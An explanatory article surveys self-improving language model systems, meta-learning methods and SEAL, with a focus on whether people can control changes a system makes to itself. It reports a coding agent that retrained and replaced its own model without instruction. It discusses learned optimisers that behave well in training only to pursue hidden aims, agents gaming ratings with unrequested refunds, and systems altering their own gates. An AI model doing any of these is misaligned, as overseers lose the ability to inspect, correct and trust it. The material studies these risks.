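# Self-adaptive and self-improving language model systems, and whether people can control them

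## Systems that change themselves, and what controlling them means

Self-adaptive language model systems keep changing themselves after their developers have built them. Some write their own training data and update themselves with it. Others store lessons in memory or rewrite the code that runs them. Researchers call this self-improvement when a system keeps the changes because they raise some measure of its performance. The idea is older than language models, but most of the work on it is very recent. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) gathered 1,250 papers on the subject in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. In the core of their collection, the number of new papers rose from fewer than ten a quarter in early 2024 to about 500 in the second quarter of 2026.

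### The parts of a system

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of its network acts on others. A large model has billions of them. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them gradually, first on an enormous body of text and then in shorter rounds, until the output becomes useful. In fine-tuning, developers train an already trained model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, something scores them, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely, so the model doesn't need example answers to copy.

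An agent is a language model inside a loop. It reads the state of its task, takes an action such as running code or sending a message, reads the result, and continues until it meets a stopping condition. Chen, Wang and Qu's definition excludes a model that someone calls once but includes the same model in a loop with tools and memory. The scaffold, which many sources call the "harness", is everything around the model that makes the loop work: the instructions, the tools, the stored memory, and the code that determines what happens next.

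Once a company releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from January 2026, gives the example of a user telling a chatbot that it did a good job, which has no effect on the weights. A chatbot that seems to remember its user has stored notes in a separate database, and the scaffold adds them to the model's input when they are relevant.

Developers have reasons to keep a model's weights fixed after release. New training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a failure called catastrophic forgetting, and a model that changed with every user's feedback would be easy to corrupt. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has also pointed out that if a model keeps learning after release, earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for it. But a model with fixed weights can't retain what it learns in use, so *Online Experiential Learning for Language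 Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes extracting lessons from users' sessions and training them back into the model. No technical barrier keeps weights fixed. In experiments that the AI security company Irregular published in September 2026 as *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent retrained and replaced the model it ran on, though nobody had told it to.

### The cycle of self-improvement

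Most self-improving systems run some version of the same five-step cycle. The system acts on a task. It collects feedback, which may be a test result, a user's rating or its own critique. It then uses the feedback and the record of its actions to propose a change to itself. An evaluator scores the proposal. The evaluator is whatever test, judge or reward is used to decide whether a change counts as an improvement. Finally, the system keeps or discards the change and starts the next task with the resulting version.

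Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give this a compact notation. They describe a system by four changeable parts: the model *M*, the memory *mem*, the tools *T* and the workflow *W*, which is the order in which steps (or several cooperating agents) follow one another. Call the whole system *A*, the record of what it did on a task *τ*, and the feedback *r*. One turn of the cycle is then

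*A′* = *f*(*A*, *τ*, *r*), where *A* = (*M*, *mem*, *T*, *W*).

The update function *f* takes the current system, its record and its feedback, and returns the next system, *A′*. It may change one or more parts of the system. *A′* then faces the next task and becomes the input to *f*, so an early change can affect every later one. In this formulation, the designer looks for the *f* that maximizes total utility over all tasks. Utility typically measures performance, and it includes safety and permission only if the designer adds them.

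*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows where they could enter by breaking *f* into parts. One mechanism proposes a set of candidate changes. A selection rule then picks one or none of them, using an estimate of how useful the change is and a separate condition on whether it is safe and authorised. The two are separate because a change's usefulness on one occasion doesn't give anyone permission to apply it everywhere. A last mechanism commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the chosen change. A gate is a check that a proposed change must pass before it becomes permanent.

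An example from Shao and colleagues illustrates the difference. Suppose a customer tells an online shop's customer service agent that a parcel arrived broken. The agent issues a refund, and the customer leaves five stars. The agent then drafts a memory note that customers who get refunds give high ratings. The evaluator compares the note with earlier conversations, where refunds and high ratings do occur together, and the note goes into memory. The next day, another customer asks when a parcel will arrive. The scaffold retrieves the note, and the agent offers a refund the customer didn't request.

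In the notation, *mem* has changed and *M* has not. Each step also worked by its own standard, since the note is accurate and the ratings may well go up. But the evaluator measured ratings, while the shop wanted problems solved at a reasonable cost. This is drift, in which behaviour moves away from what the developers intended over successive changes. A gate that checked only ratings would have let the note through, but one that checked whether anyone had authorised the agent to give away more money would have caught it. The shop can still delete the note, though it will not get the refunds back. Deleting the note is a small case of rollback, the return of a system to an earlier recorded version.

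### Four things that share a name

People use "self-improvement" to mean at least four different things, and a good way to tell them apart is by what remains after the task ends.

When a model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, it changes the answer but not the system that receives the next question. The revised answer may also be no better than the draft. Chen, Wang and Qu cite an influential negative result by Huang and colleagues, who found that without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and can make their answers worse by trying. Almost every newer system in the survey therefore uses some external signal, such as the result of running the code.

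Adaptation to a task lasts somewhat longer. The system might gather examples in the text it is working with, or update some of its weights for the length of a session, which is called test-time training. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) excludes temporary state, such as intermediate plans and short-term working memory, from its definition of self-improvement because a system typically discards it when the task ends.

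For an improvement to last, later tasks must inherit the change, which the system can make to its weights or its scaffold. Ren and colleagues write that scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to undo, while weight changes take more computation and have stable effects across the model's whole behaviour. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. Adapting through text alone is quick and takes little computation, but it typically cannot match the gains from updating weights. Updating weights, however, can cause forgetting.

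A system can also improve the procedure it uses to improve, which in the notation means changing *f*. The service agent would do this if it rewrote its rule for selecting lessons, say by checking each note against the shop's costs as well as its ratings. Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement that also makes the system, or its successor, better at improving itself. A system can improve for a long time without recursive self-improvement. Chen, Wang and Qu cite industrial training pipelines that preserve what a model learned in each round but accumulate no knowledge about how to run the next round.

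Working examples of this last kind are rare. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reviews 45 self-improving systems and finds that the improvement procedure is almost always a fixed program, so that "the loop improves the system but nothing improves the loop". In 69% of the systems, the loop also relies on a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. The gains are real, but they only demonstrate better performance on that kind of target.

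### What changes, and who checks

The 1,250-paper survey gives a wider view of where research stands. Chen, Wang and Qu sort the papers first by what the system improves:

| What the system improves | Typical means | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour during use | Revised answers, temporary weight updates, changes to the scaffold | 393 |
| Its weights, in a training phase | Training data, rewards or tasks that the model generates itself | 340 |
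| Its evaluator | Better judges, tests and scoring rules | 318 |
| The research process | Agents that propose hypotheses, run experiments and discover algorithms | 139 |

The other 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

The second axis is how much people are involved in the cycle. At one end, a person reviews every change, as when a programmer reads an AI's suggested code before accepting it. In the middle, the feedback is automatic, but people audit the results and decide what goes into use. At the other end, the loop is closed, and the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review.

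Nearly all the papers study what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed evaluator outside itself. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, by contrast, the system also changes the criteria or machinery it uses to judge improvement, so no fixed outside standard remains. There are few examples of a closed loop that rewrites its own evaluator, which is the combination that matters most for safety.

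The finding that people still audit most loops is only partly reassuring. The counts are approximate, since keyword rules did much of the sorting and a single annotator made the corrections. A larger problem is that the finding covers only published research. It reflects the practice of leading AI companies only as far as they publish it, and outsiders probably know least about the most advanced systems.

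### From Good's argument to present systems

The British statistician I. J. Good sketched the classic argument about self-improving machines in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) and developed it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. For decades afterwards, researchers had only partial versions of the idea. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO modified its own rules of thumb, but, as Ren and colleagues recount, it depended heavily on a person to remove the bad ones.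 Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote that survey, proposed in 1987 to evolve learning procedures themselves, and later designed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky defined recursive self-improvement in the 2000s as improvement in the capacity to improve. Language models then made self-modification practical, because a system can now express a change to itself in ordinary language or readable code, whereas older systems had to search through low-level instructions or raw weights. In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues presented a model with 27 billion weights that diagnosed its own failures in mathematics and edited its weights directly, which raised its accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 problems it had not seen, as Faisal (2026) reported in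 *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, whose June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* traces a path from programmers working by hand to agents that build and train their own successors. Anthropic says that last stage has not yet arrived and warns that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control.

### What it means to control a changing system

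Good argued that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity*). *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, instead assigns control to a controller outside the AI system. It defines controllability as the property that allows this controller to intervene. The system must be able to show its state to the controller, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A system is out of control when it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or execute such instructions.

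Controlling a system that changes itself means controlling its changes as well as its actions, and this controllability has five parts. People must be able to foresee, before a change takes effect, roughly how it will alter later behaviour; inspect what changed and why; stop a single change or the whole cycle; reverse a change by restoring an earlier version and undoing what the change has spread to; and redirect the system by giving it a different aim for its later changes. Inspection corresponds to the first ISO condition, and stopping, reversing and redirecting correspond to the second. Foresight goes beyond the ISO conditions and is needed because the system may change after people have tested it.

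A system that only revises its answers is not much harder to control, because the system is unchanged afterwards and a person can read the result. Temporary adaptation makes a system harder to predict, for the reason Choi gave, and harder to inspect. If something goes wrong during a session, the adapted version may be gone by the time anyone investigates, unless the operator kept a record of it.

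People can inspect lasting changes to a system's memory and instructions. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, an article on current practice, describes systems that revise their instructions and test proposed changes while a person approves each one, and calls these methods comparatively cheap, inspectable and reversible. But a person can read a note without foreseeing how the system will use it. The refund note was true and harmless as a record of past conversations, and became expensive when it started to guide new ones. Chen, Feng and colleagues describe how a stored item can gain authority in this way, moving from observation to evidence, then to instruction, and finally to a standing rule of the workflow.

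Weight updates are the hardest changes to inspect, because nobody can read billions of altered numbers and tell how they will affect the model's behavior. Gradient Flow lists data quality, privacy, forgetting, poisoning, auditing and rollback among the issues a team must settle before letting a deployed model routinely change itself.

Sources differ on which kind of change is harder to reverse. Ren and colleagues call scaffold changes more reversible, whereas Chen, Wang and Qu observe that developers can roll back a bad weight update, while a corrupted skill in a shared library spreads. Both can be right, depending on whether the change has spread. Within one system, deleting a line of memory is easier than retraining the model, and restoring old weights also discards anything useful the model has learned since. Once other agents have copied the line or built new rules on it, deleting the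 original is not enough, and someone has to trace those copies and rules.

A change to the evaluator or the improvement procedure makes all five parts of control harder. Foresight is harder because each round may work by different rules from the last. Good, writing of machines that other machines would design, asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Stopping depends on gates, and a system that can write to its own procedure may be able to alter them. Redirection is affected most, because people ordinarily redirect a self-improving system by changing what its evaluator rewards. If the service agent may rewrite the rule that scores its notes, a shop owner who sets a new target cannot be sure that the target will still apply after the next round.

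## Meta-learning: how a model learns to learn

A service agent that rewrote its rule for selecting lessons would be changing how it learns. A much older way to improve a learning procedure is to train it. In meta-learning, a model practises on many tasks, and training rewards it for how well it performs after adapting to each one. SEAL, a recent system in which a language model writes its own training data, has the same structure.

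### Two nested loops

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's outputs are. For each weight, the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. Training uses gradient descent, which moves each weight a little in the opposite direction. A number called the step size, or learning rate, determines how far.

Meta-learning puts one learning process inside another. The inner loop adapts the model to a single task using a small amount of data. The outer loop measures how well the adapted model does on fresh data from the same task, and uses the result to improve the inner loop's starting point or its update rule. Let θ be the starting weights, *U* the update rule, and φ any adjustable settings of that rule, such as its step size. The outer loop chooses θ and φ to minimise

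*E*[ *L*( *U*(θ, φ, *D*), *D′* ) ].

Here *D* is the small set of examples the model learns from, *D′* is the fresh set that tests it, *L* is the loss, and *E* is the average over a family of tasks. The objective counts the loss only after the model adapts, so a good starting point may perform badly before then. *Alpha MAML* (2019) also writes the objective with separate training and test data. With this separation, a rule that only memorised *D* would do badly on *D′*.

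The best-known version is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced before large language models existed. It keeps ordinary gradient descent as the update rule and learns the starting weights. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the family.
2. For each task, take a gradient step on a few examples: θ′ = θ − α∇*L*(θ, *D*), where α is the inner step size.
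3. Measure the loss of the adapted weights θ′ on new examples from that task.
4. Add up these losses and move the original weights to reduce the sum: θ ← θ − β∇Σ*L*(θ′, *D′*), where β is the outer step size.

The adapted weights θ′ are then discarded, and the next round begins from the improved θ. The fourth step takes a lot of computation because θ′ itself came from a gradient step, so the update requires the gradient of a gradient. Finn and colleagues found that dropping this second-order part barely reduced performance.

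In one test of MAML, a network had to tell apart five kinds of object it had never seen, given a single picture of each. MAML reached 48.7% accuracy, whereas a conventionally pretrained network reached 28.9% after fine-tuning, and guessing would give 20%. Another test used sine curves of varying height and position. Given points from only one half of a curve, the MAML network could fill in the other half. Every curve in its training tasks was a sine wave, and training had built that assumption into the network. The assumption allowed it to fit a new sine curve from a few points, but would cause errors on other kinds of curve.

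### A learner with one parameter

The objective is simple enough to work through by hand for a model with a single parameter, θ, that starts at 2. The loss is the squared distance to a target *c*, and the family contains two tasks, one with target 1 and one with target 3. At the start the loss is 1 on either task. The gradient is 2(θ − *c*), so one step gives

θ′ = θ − 2α(θ − *c*), and the remaining loss is (1 − 2α)²(θ − *c*)².

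With a step size of 0.1, the parameter moves to 1.8 on the first task and to 2.2 on the second, and the loss on each falls from 1 to 0.64. The outer loop can't improve the starting point, because 2 is already midway between the targets. But Finn and colleagues also allow the outer loop to learn the step size, α. An outer step of size 0.1 raises α from 0.1 to 0.42, the next raises it to 0.484, and it settles at 0.5. At that value, 1 − 2α is zero, and a single inner step reaches either target.

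Suppose someone gives both learners a target of 10, which the developers did not intend. The learner with the small step moves from 2 to 3.6, while the meta-trained learner moves straight to 10. The training that made it learn faster also makes it adopt a wrong lesson faster. It practised only on targets the developers wanted it to reach, so nothing in its training distinguished good lessons from bad ones.

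The fast learner also corrects errors faster. If the next target is 3, it returns to 3 in one step, while the slow learner only moves from 3.6 to 3.48. But someone has to notice the error and supply a correct target, and by then the system may have acted on the wrong one. Resetting the parameter to 2 undoes the effect of the wrong target but leaves the step size at 0.5, so the next wrong target will change the parameter just as quickly.

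Developers can train for caution by including bad lessons in the practice tasks. Suppose one task in ten mistakenly gives the target as 10, while the outer loop still scores the result against the true target of 1 or 3. With the start held at 2, the best step size drops from 0.5 to about 0.06. When given the target 10, the learner now moves only to about 3, but it also learns much less from good lessons, leaving about 77% of the loss on them. The outer loop can adjust only for the kinds of error that the developers thought to include.

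### Learning without changing any weights

A language model given a few French words with their English translations can often translate the next word in the list. This is in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay the same. Training is the outer loop of meta-learning, and the inner loop runs inside the network as it processes the examples.

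To find out whether this is really learning, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, chose tasks with known best answers. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on lists of numbers instead of text. Each list contained pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, in which the output is a weighted sum of the 20 numbers in the input. The network had to predict the output for a new input from the pairs before it. Twenty examples are enough for the standard method, least squares, to determine the rule and predict without error. The transformer, with 9.5 million weights, had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

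The network couldn't have achieved that result by recalling a rule from training. It saw 32 million rules in training, but even the closest of them would have given an error of about 0.2 on a new rule. The network did about as well when Garg and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 rules, the closest of which would have given an error of about 0.5. They also trained transformers to learn small neural networks and decision trees from examples. So the weights held a procedure for working out a rule from data, which the developers had not written.

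Whether training produces a general procedure depends heavily on the tasks. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits by scrambling the images and shuffling the labels. With few tasks, the transformer memorised them. With more, it learned to recognise which training task it was facing, so it improved as it saw more examples, but only on familiar tasks. General learning required a large enough model and at least 8,192 tasks. The model then improved on unseen tasks too, including classifying pictures of clothing, where its accuracy after 99 examples was 62%, compared with 48% for MAML. On small colour photographs with ten possible answers, it reached only 19%.

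On familiar tasks, a model's performance rises with each example whether it is recognising a task it already knows or learning a new one. Only tests on unfamiliar tasks can distinguish the two. A developer who tests a model only on tasks like those it was trained on can therefore be wrong about which procedure it acquired.

Both experiments trained the network explicitly to learn from examples, whereas language models are mostly trained to predict the next piece of text. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) came closer to this by training transformers only to predict the next item in artificial sequences. They proved that one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out a step of gradient descent on its prediction errors so far, then found parts of such a mechanism in trained networks. Early layers joined each item to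 the one before it, which produces the input-output pairs that a gradient step needs, and later layers used these pairs to fit a small temporary model of the sequence.

Researchers don't yet know how much of this carries over to large language models. These models clearly adapt to examples in their input, but Garg and colleagues point out that a model might be learning a new task or recalling one of the vast number seen in training, and that with text there is no clean way to rule out recall. The theory covers much smaller systems. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for gradient descent to emerge in a transformer with a single linear layer, and finds that without it the network generally does something else. The small experiments show that ordinary training can produce a learning algorithm in a transformer, but they don't identify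 which algorithm, or mixture of algorithms, a commercial language model uses.

### Agents that learn over several attempts

Developers can train this ability directly in agents. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each attempt is rewarded separately, so an agent gets no credit for a failure that teaches it something. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed the unit of training from one attempt to a series of three. In their system, LaMer, the model writes a reflection on each failure and a plan for the next try, then reads both on its next attempt. Its weights change only between rounds of training, not between attempts.

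The credit for an attempt includes a share of the rewards that follow it:

*G*ₙ = *g*ₙ + γ*g*ₙ₊₁ + γ²*g*ₙ₊₂ + …

Here *g*ₙ is the reward from attempt *n*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1, usually 0.6 in these experiments. Leaving aside a further discount within each attempt, a failed first try gets a credit of 0.6 if the second succeeds and 0.36 if only the third does. The reflection also gets credit from the reward of the next attempt. If γ is zero, each attempt is credited only with its own reward. A high γ encourages the agent to gather information early, and the best value depended on the task.

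Jiang and colleagues tested a model with 4 billion weights on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), MineSweeper and a simulated web shop. They compared it with the strongest of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods, which trained on the same number of attempts. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Task | First attempt, ordinary training | First attempt, LaMer | Within three attempts, ordinary training | Within three attempts, LaMer |
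|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Web shop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

The ordinary agent hardly improves on a second or third attempt, because it mostly repeats itself. The LaMer agent often does worse at first and then overtakes it. It also did better on unfamiliar chores. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of household chore in a text-based simulation and tested them on two others. The LaMer agent succeeded 81% of the time on one and 50% on the other, compared with 58% and 36% for the ordinary agent. The new chores were still much like the old ones, and LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts have to run one after another.

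The model did better on all three tasks when it could read only its reflections than when it could also reread the full history. On MineSweeper, its success rate was 80.5% with reflections alone and 74.4% with both. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections give more concise guidance. Without the history, though, the model would have no record to check a reflection against, so an error in one would strongly influence what it does.

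*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to settings with several agents, where a player has to work out an opponent's strategy and then exploit it. Its training objective counts only the reward from the final episode. That is a sensible way to encourage experiments in a game, but elsewhere early attempts have real consequences. A shop's service agent trained this way could increase its final reward by giving an early customer an unnecessary refund to see what happened, unless the developers penalized such trials in the reward.

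### Models that update themselves as they read

Other researchers have built the inner loop into the model's architecture, so that some weights change while it reads. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applies MAML's idea to a language model. The model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in a long document, compares the prediction with the real text, and takes a gradient step after every thousand tokens or so. The outer loop trains the starting weights so that the model predicts well after these steps. In a small demonstration, starting weights trained without regard to later updates gave little benefit, but meta-trained weights nearly matched a standard transformer that can look back at every earlier token.

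With 3 billion weights, the full system predicted text slightly better than the standard transformer at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000. It was faster because it compressed what it read, but this lost details. The standard transformer retrieved a number hidden in 128,000 tokens of text 86% of the time, while the new system did so 5% of the time. To protect what the model learned before, Tandon and colleagues update only a quarter of the network's blocks and place a fixed layer next to each layer that changes.

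Their update rule is still gradient descent, which people wrote. In Hope, a model from Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, the model supplies much of the rule itself. An ordinary transformer uses fixed matrices to turn each token into a key, under which it files information, and a value, the information it files. Hope replaces these with small networks that keep changing as the text goes by. Other small networks produce the learning rate η and a retention rate α, which sets how much old content to keep (it is not MAML's step size). If one correction term is left out, each network *M* changes at token *t* by

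*M*ₜ = αₜ*M*ₜ₋₁ − ηₜ∇*L*(*M*ₜ₋₁; *k*ₜ, *v̂*ₜ).

*M* itself generates the target *v̂*ₜ. The model therefore generates what each of its parts should learn, how strongly each part should learn it, and how much each should forget, and all of these can change within one document. The outer loop sets the starting state of every part.

With 1.3 billion weights, Hope averaged 58.0 on a set of language and common-sense tests. Titans, an earlier design by some of the same researchers, averaged 56.8, and a strong standard transformer averaged 53.4. When Behrouz and colleagues froze the part that produces values, accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 58.1% to 55.1%, a larger drop than for any other part they removed. The gains are modest, though, and the models are small. The standard transformer scored higher on all six tests of recalling facts from a text, in one case by 67 points to 42.

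A rule that the model controls can become unstable. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts Hope's self-modifying part to image recognition, reports a "stability barrier" when the updates are unconstrained, and adds a scheme to control their step size. The one-parameter learner shows a similar instability when its step size is above 1. Each update then overshoots the target by more than the distance it started from, so the loss grows.

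### What developers set and what training finds

In all these designs, developers choose the outer objective and the family of tasks. Training finds the rest, and how much that covers varies:

| Design | Source of the update rule | What changes on a new task | How to undo the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Developers, who chose gradient descent | The weights | Reload the starting weights |
| Test-time training on long documents | Developers, who chose gradient descent | Some of the weights | Reload the starting weights |
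| In-context learning | Training | The network's internal activity | Clear the context |
| LaMer | Training, within a format that developers set | Written reflections | Delete the reflections |
| Hope | Training, then the model's own adjustments | Small internal networks | Restore their starting states |

In every row, what the system learned looks easy to reverse, at least until the system has acted on it. In most of this work, the outer loop also ends before release. *GradLev* (2026), another method for updating a language model as it reads, keeps the learned settings of its update rule fixed in use. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) similarly separates slow weights, which hold the method of updating, from fast weights, which hold a memory of the current text. Meta-learning of this kind is not recursive self-improvement, because what the model learns in use doesn't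 improve the outer loop.

Foresight and inspection are much harder. MAML's update rule is one line of code that anyone can read, but the rule followed by Garg and colleagues' transformer is spread over 9.5 million parameters, and they had to infer what it does from the model's predictions. LaMer's reflections are in plain English but, like the refund note, they don't show how the model will use them. Past experience in an agent's context can also shift its behaviour without any change to its weights.

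To change how a meta-learned model learns, developers have to change the objective or the training tasks, run the outer loop again, and test the result, because they can't edit the learning procedure directly. The tests need to include tasks unlike those in training, or developers may mistake a narrow procedure for a general one.

### When a learned procedure has its own objective

A learned procedure may also pursue an objective that nobody chose. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, before there was much evidence for or against it. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser, but a bottle cap is not, because it keeps water in without searching for anything.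 If gradient descent produces a network that itself runs a search, they call that network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". The developers specify the base objective used in training, but they do not specify the network's own objective, which is called the mesa-objective.

The argument begins with the premise that training will sometimes favour such networks. A large set of fixed habits is enough for noughts and crosses, but varied tasks reward a general method for finding good actions. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a small model. Suppose that training has an amount *P* of optimisation to spend and that the environment contains *N* situations, each needing its own behaviour. Building a search of strength *x* into the network uses up *f*(*x*), and the rest is divided among the situations. Each situation then benefits from

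(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

A little more search is worthwhile whenever the extra effort it takes, *f′*(*x*), is less than *N*, the number of situations. If a unit of search takes 50 units of effort, it is worth adding for a thousand situations but not for ten. The model assumes that situations have nothing in common, which is rarely true, and Hubinger and colleagues say that it rests on questionable simplifications. Gradient descent also has to reach the search algorithm through small improvements, and a partly built one may be useless. Limits on how long a network may take to answer also favour ready-made habits over search.

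A further premise is that training scores a network's outputs, not its objective. Suppose an agent learns to find the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards, so reward alone can't determine which objective the agent learns. Varying the colour of the doors would fix this case, but in a complex environment many other objectives will earn the same rewards.

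Hubinger and colleagues also expect training to favour substitutes for the intended objective, because these are often simpler to represent or quicker to pursue. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but left them with desires for food and company. A cleaning robot might come to value the dust in its vacuum cleaner. It would clean ordinary floors well, but it might also vacuum the soil out of a potted plant because that would collect more.

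After training, the network's behaviour depends on the mesa-objective, and the base objective no longer has any influence. If conditions then change, so that the maze has blue doors and red furniture, the agent may navigate as skilfully as ever but go to the furniture. This is worse than a loss of skill, because the agent competently pursues the wrong goal. In the case that worries Hubinger and colleagues most, a network pursues the base objective during training only as a means to some other end, so its good behaviour is no evidence of its aims.

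The argument is weakest in assuming that large neural networks contain anything that deserves to be called an "objective". A network may hold many habits and partial methods without searching for any single thing. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition, that researchers can see little of what happens inside networks, and that the link from search to coherent objectives is an unproven assumption. They present evolution only as an analogy, and they wrote in 2019 that systems at the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers.

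Later work supports the first premise better than the rest. The mechanism von Oswald and colleagues found is a learned optimiser that emerged from plain prediction training, but its objective was to reduce prediction error on the current sequence, which is very close to what training rewarded. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a broad survey, finds overwhelming evidence that transformers can solve simple learning tasks by this kind of internal optimisation, but lists the range of objectives they can support as a key unknown. These experiments show that learned optimisation occurs in small networks, but not whether a network will adopt an objective that conflicts with its training.

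The failures involving the red door and the target of 10 call for different remedies. The one-parameter learner worked as designed but learned from bad data, so screening incoming data would have protected it. The maze agent received accurate rewards throughout, so checking its data would have found no fault. More varied training would help to pin down its objective, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that variety also makes a learned search more likely. They suggest selecting networks partly by their internal workings, but in 2019 they considered this out of reach because researchers couldn't yet see those workings well enough.

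## Models that write their own weight updates

In most of the methods described so far, the inner loop's training examples come from outside the model, but a language model can also write them itself. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, SEAL, in which the model does this. The model reads something new and writes a text to learn from, called a self-edit, and the system then fine-tunes the model on it. The self-edit sometimes also specifies settings for the weight update, such as the learning rate.

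### How SEAL trains a model to write self-edits

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a context *C*, such as a passage, together with a test *τ*, such as questions about the passage.
2. Have the model, with weights θ, read *C* and write a self-edit *SE*.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on *SE*, which gives the copy new weights θ′.
4. Give the copy the test without letting it see the passage.
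5. Compute the reward: *r*(*SE*, *τ*, θ) = 1 if the copy does better on *τ* than the original did, and 0 otherwise.
6. Train the original to write more self-edits like those that earned a 1, and discard the copy.

The third step is the inner loop and the last is the outer loop. MAML's outer loop optimizes the model's initial weights, while SEAL's optimizes the training examples.

The inner loop has to run hundreds of times, so it uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains a correction to it, *W′* = *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, the correction has about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*.

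The reward for a self-edit depends on θ, which is unusual. In arithmetic training, by contrast, a correct answer is correct whichever version of the model wrote it. Suppose a model can answer two of five questions about a passage, and a self-edit raises that to four. The self-edit gets a reward of 1. After more training, the model may be able to answer four questions without any edit, and the same self-edit would then get a 0. Stored pairs of self-edits and rewards therefore become outdated as the weights change, so Zweiger and colleagues sample new self-edits from the current model in every round and score them on that same model.

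They first tried GRPO and PPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, but found the training unstable. They settled on a simpler method, ReST^EM, which samples a batch of self-edits, drops those with a reward of 0, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The mathematics behind this is short. For *N* contexts with *M* self-edits each, the estimated gradient of the outer loss is

−(1/*NM*) Σ *r* ∇log *p*(*SE* | *C*),

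where *p*(*SE* | *C*) is the probability that the model writes that self-edit after reading *C*. When *r* is 0 the term vanishes, and what remains is the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning on the edits that helped. This is an approximation. It treats *r* as a constant, although *r* depends on θ, because nobody can differentiate through a whole cycle of training and testing.

A binary reward also gives the outer loop no way to distinguish a self-edit that makes the model worse from one that has no effect, because both score 0. The reward covers only *τ*, so an edit that taught the model the passage but damaged its arithmetic would earn a 1.

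### Learning the contents of a passage

The larger of the two experiments used SQuAD, a collection of encyclopedia passages with human-written questions about them. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, read a passage and listed its implications. The system fine-tuned the model on the list and the passage, then asked it the questions without showing the passage. In each of two rounds of reinforcement learning, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the system kept the best one per passage. Zweiger and colleagues then tested the result on 200 other passages with 974 questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

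| Training data | One passage at a time | All 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and SEAL's self-edits | 47.0 | 43.8 |

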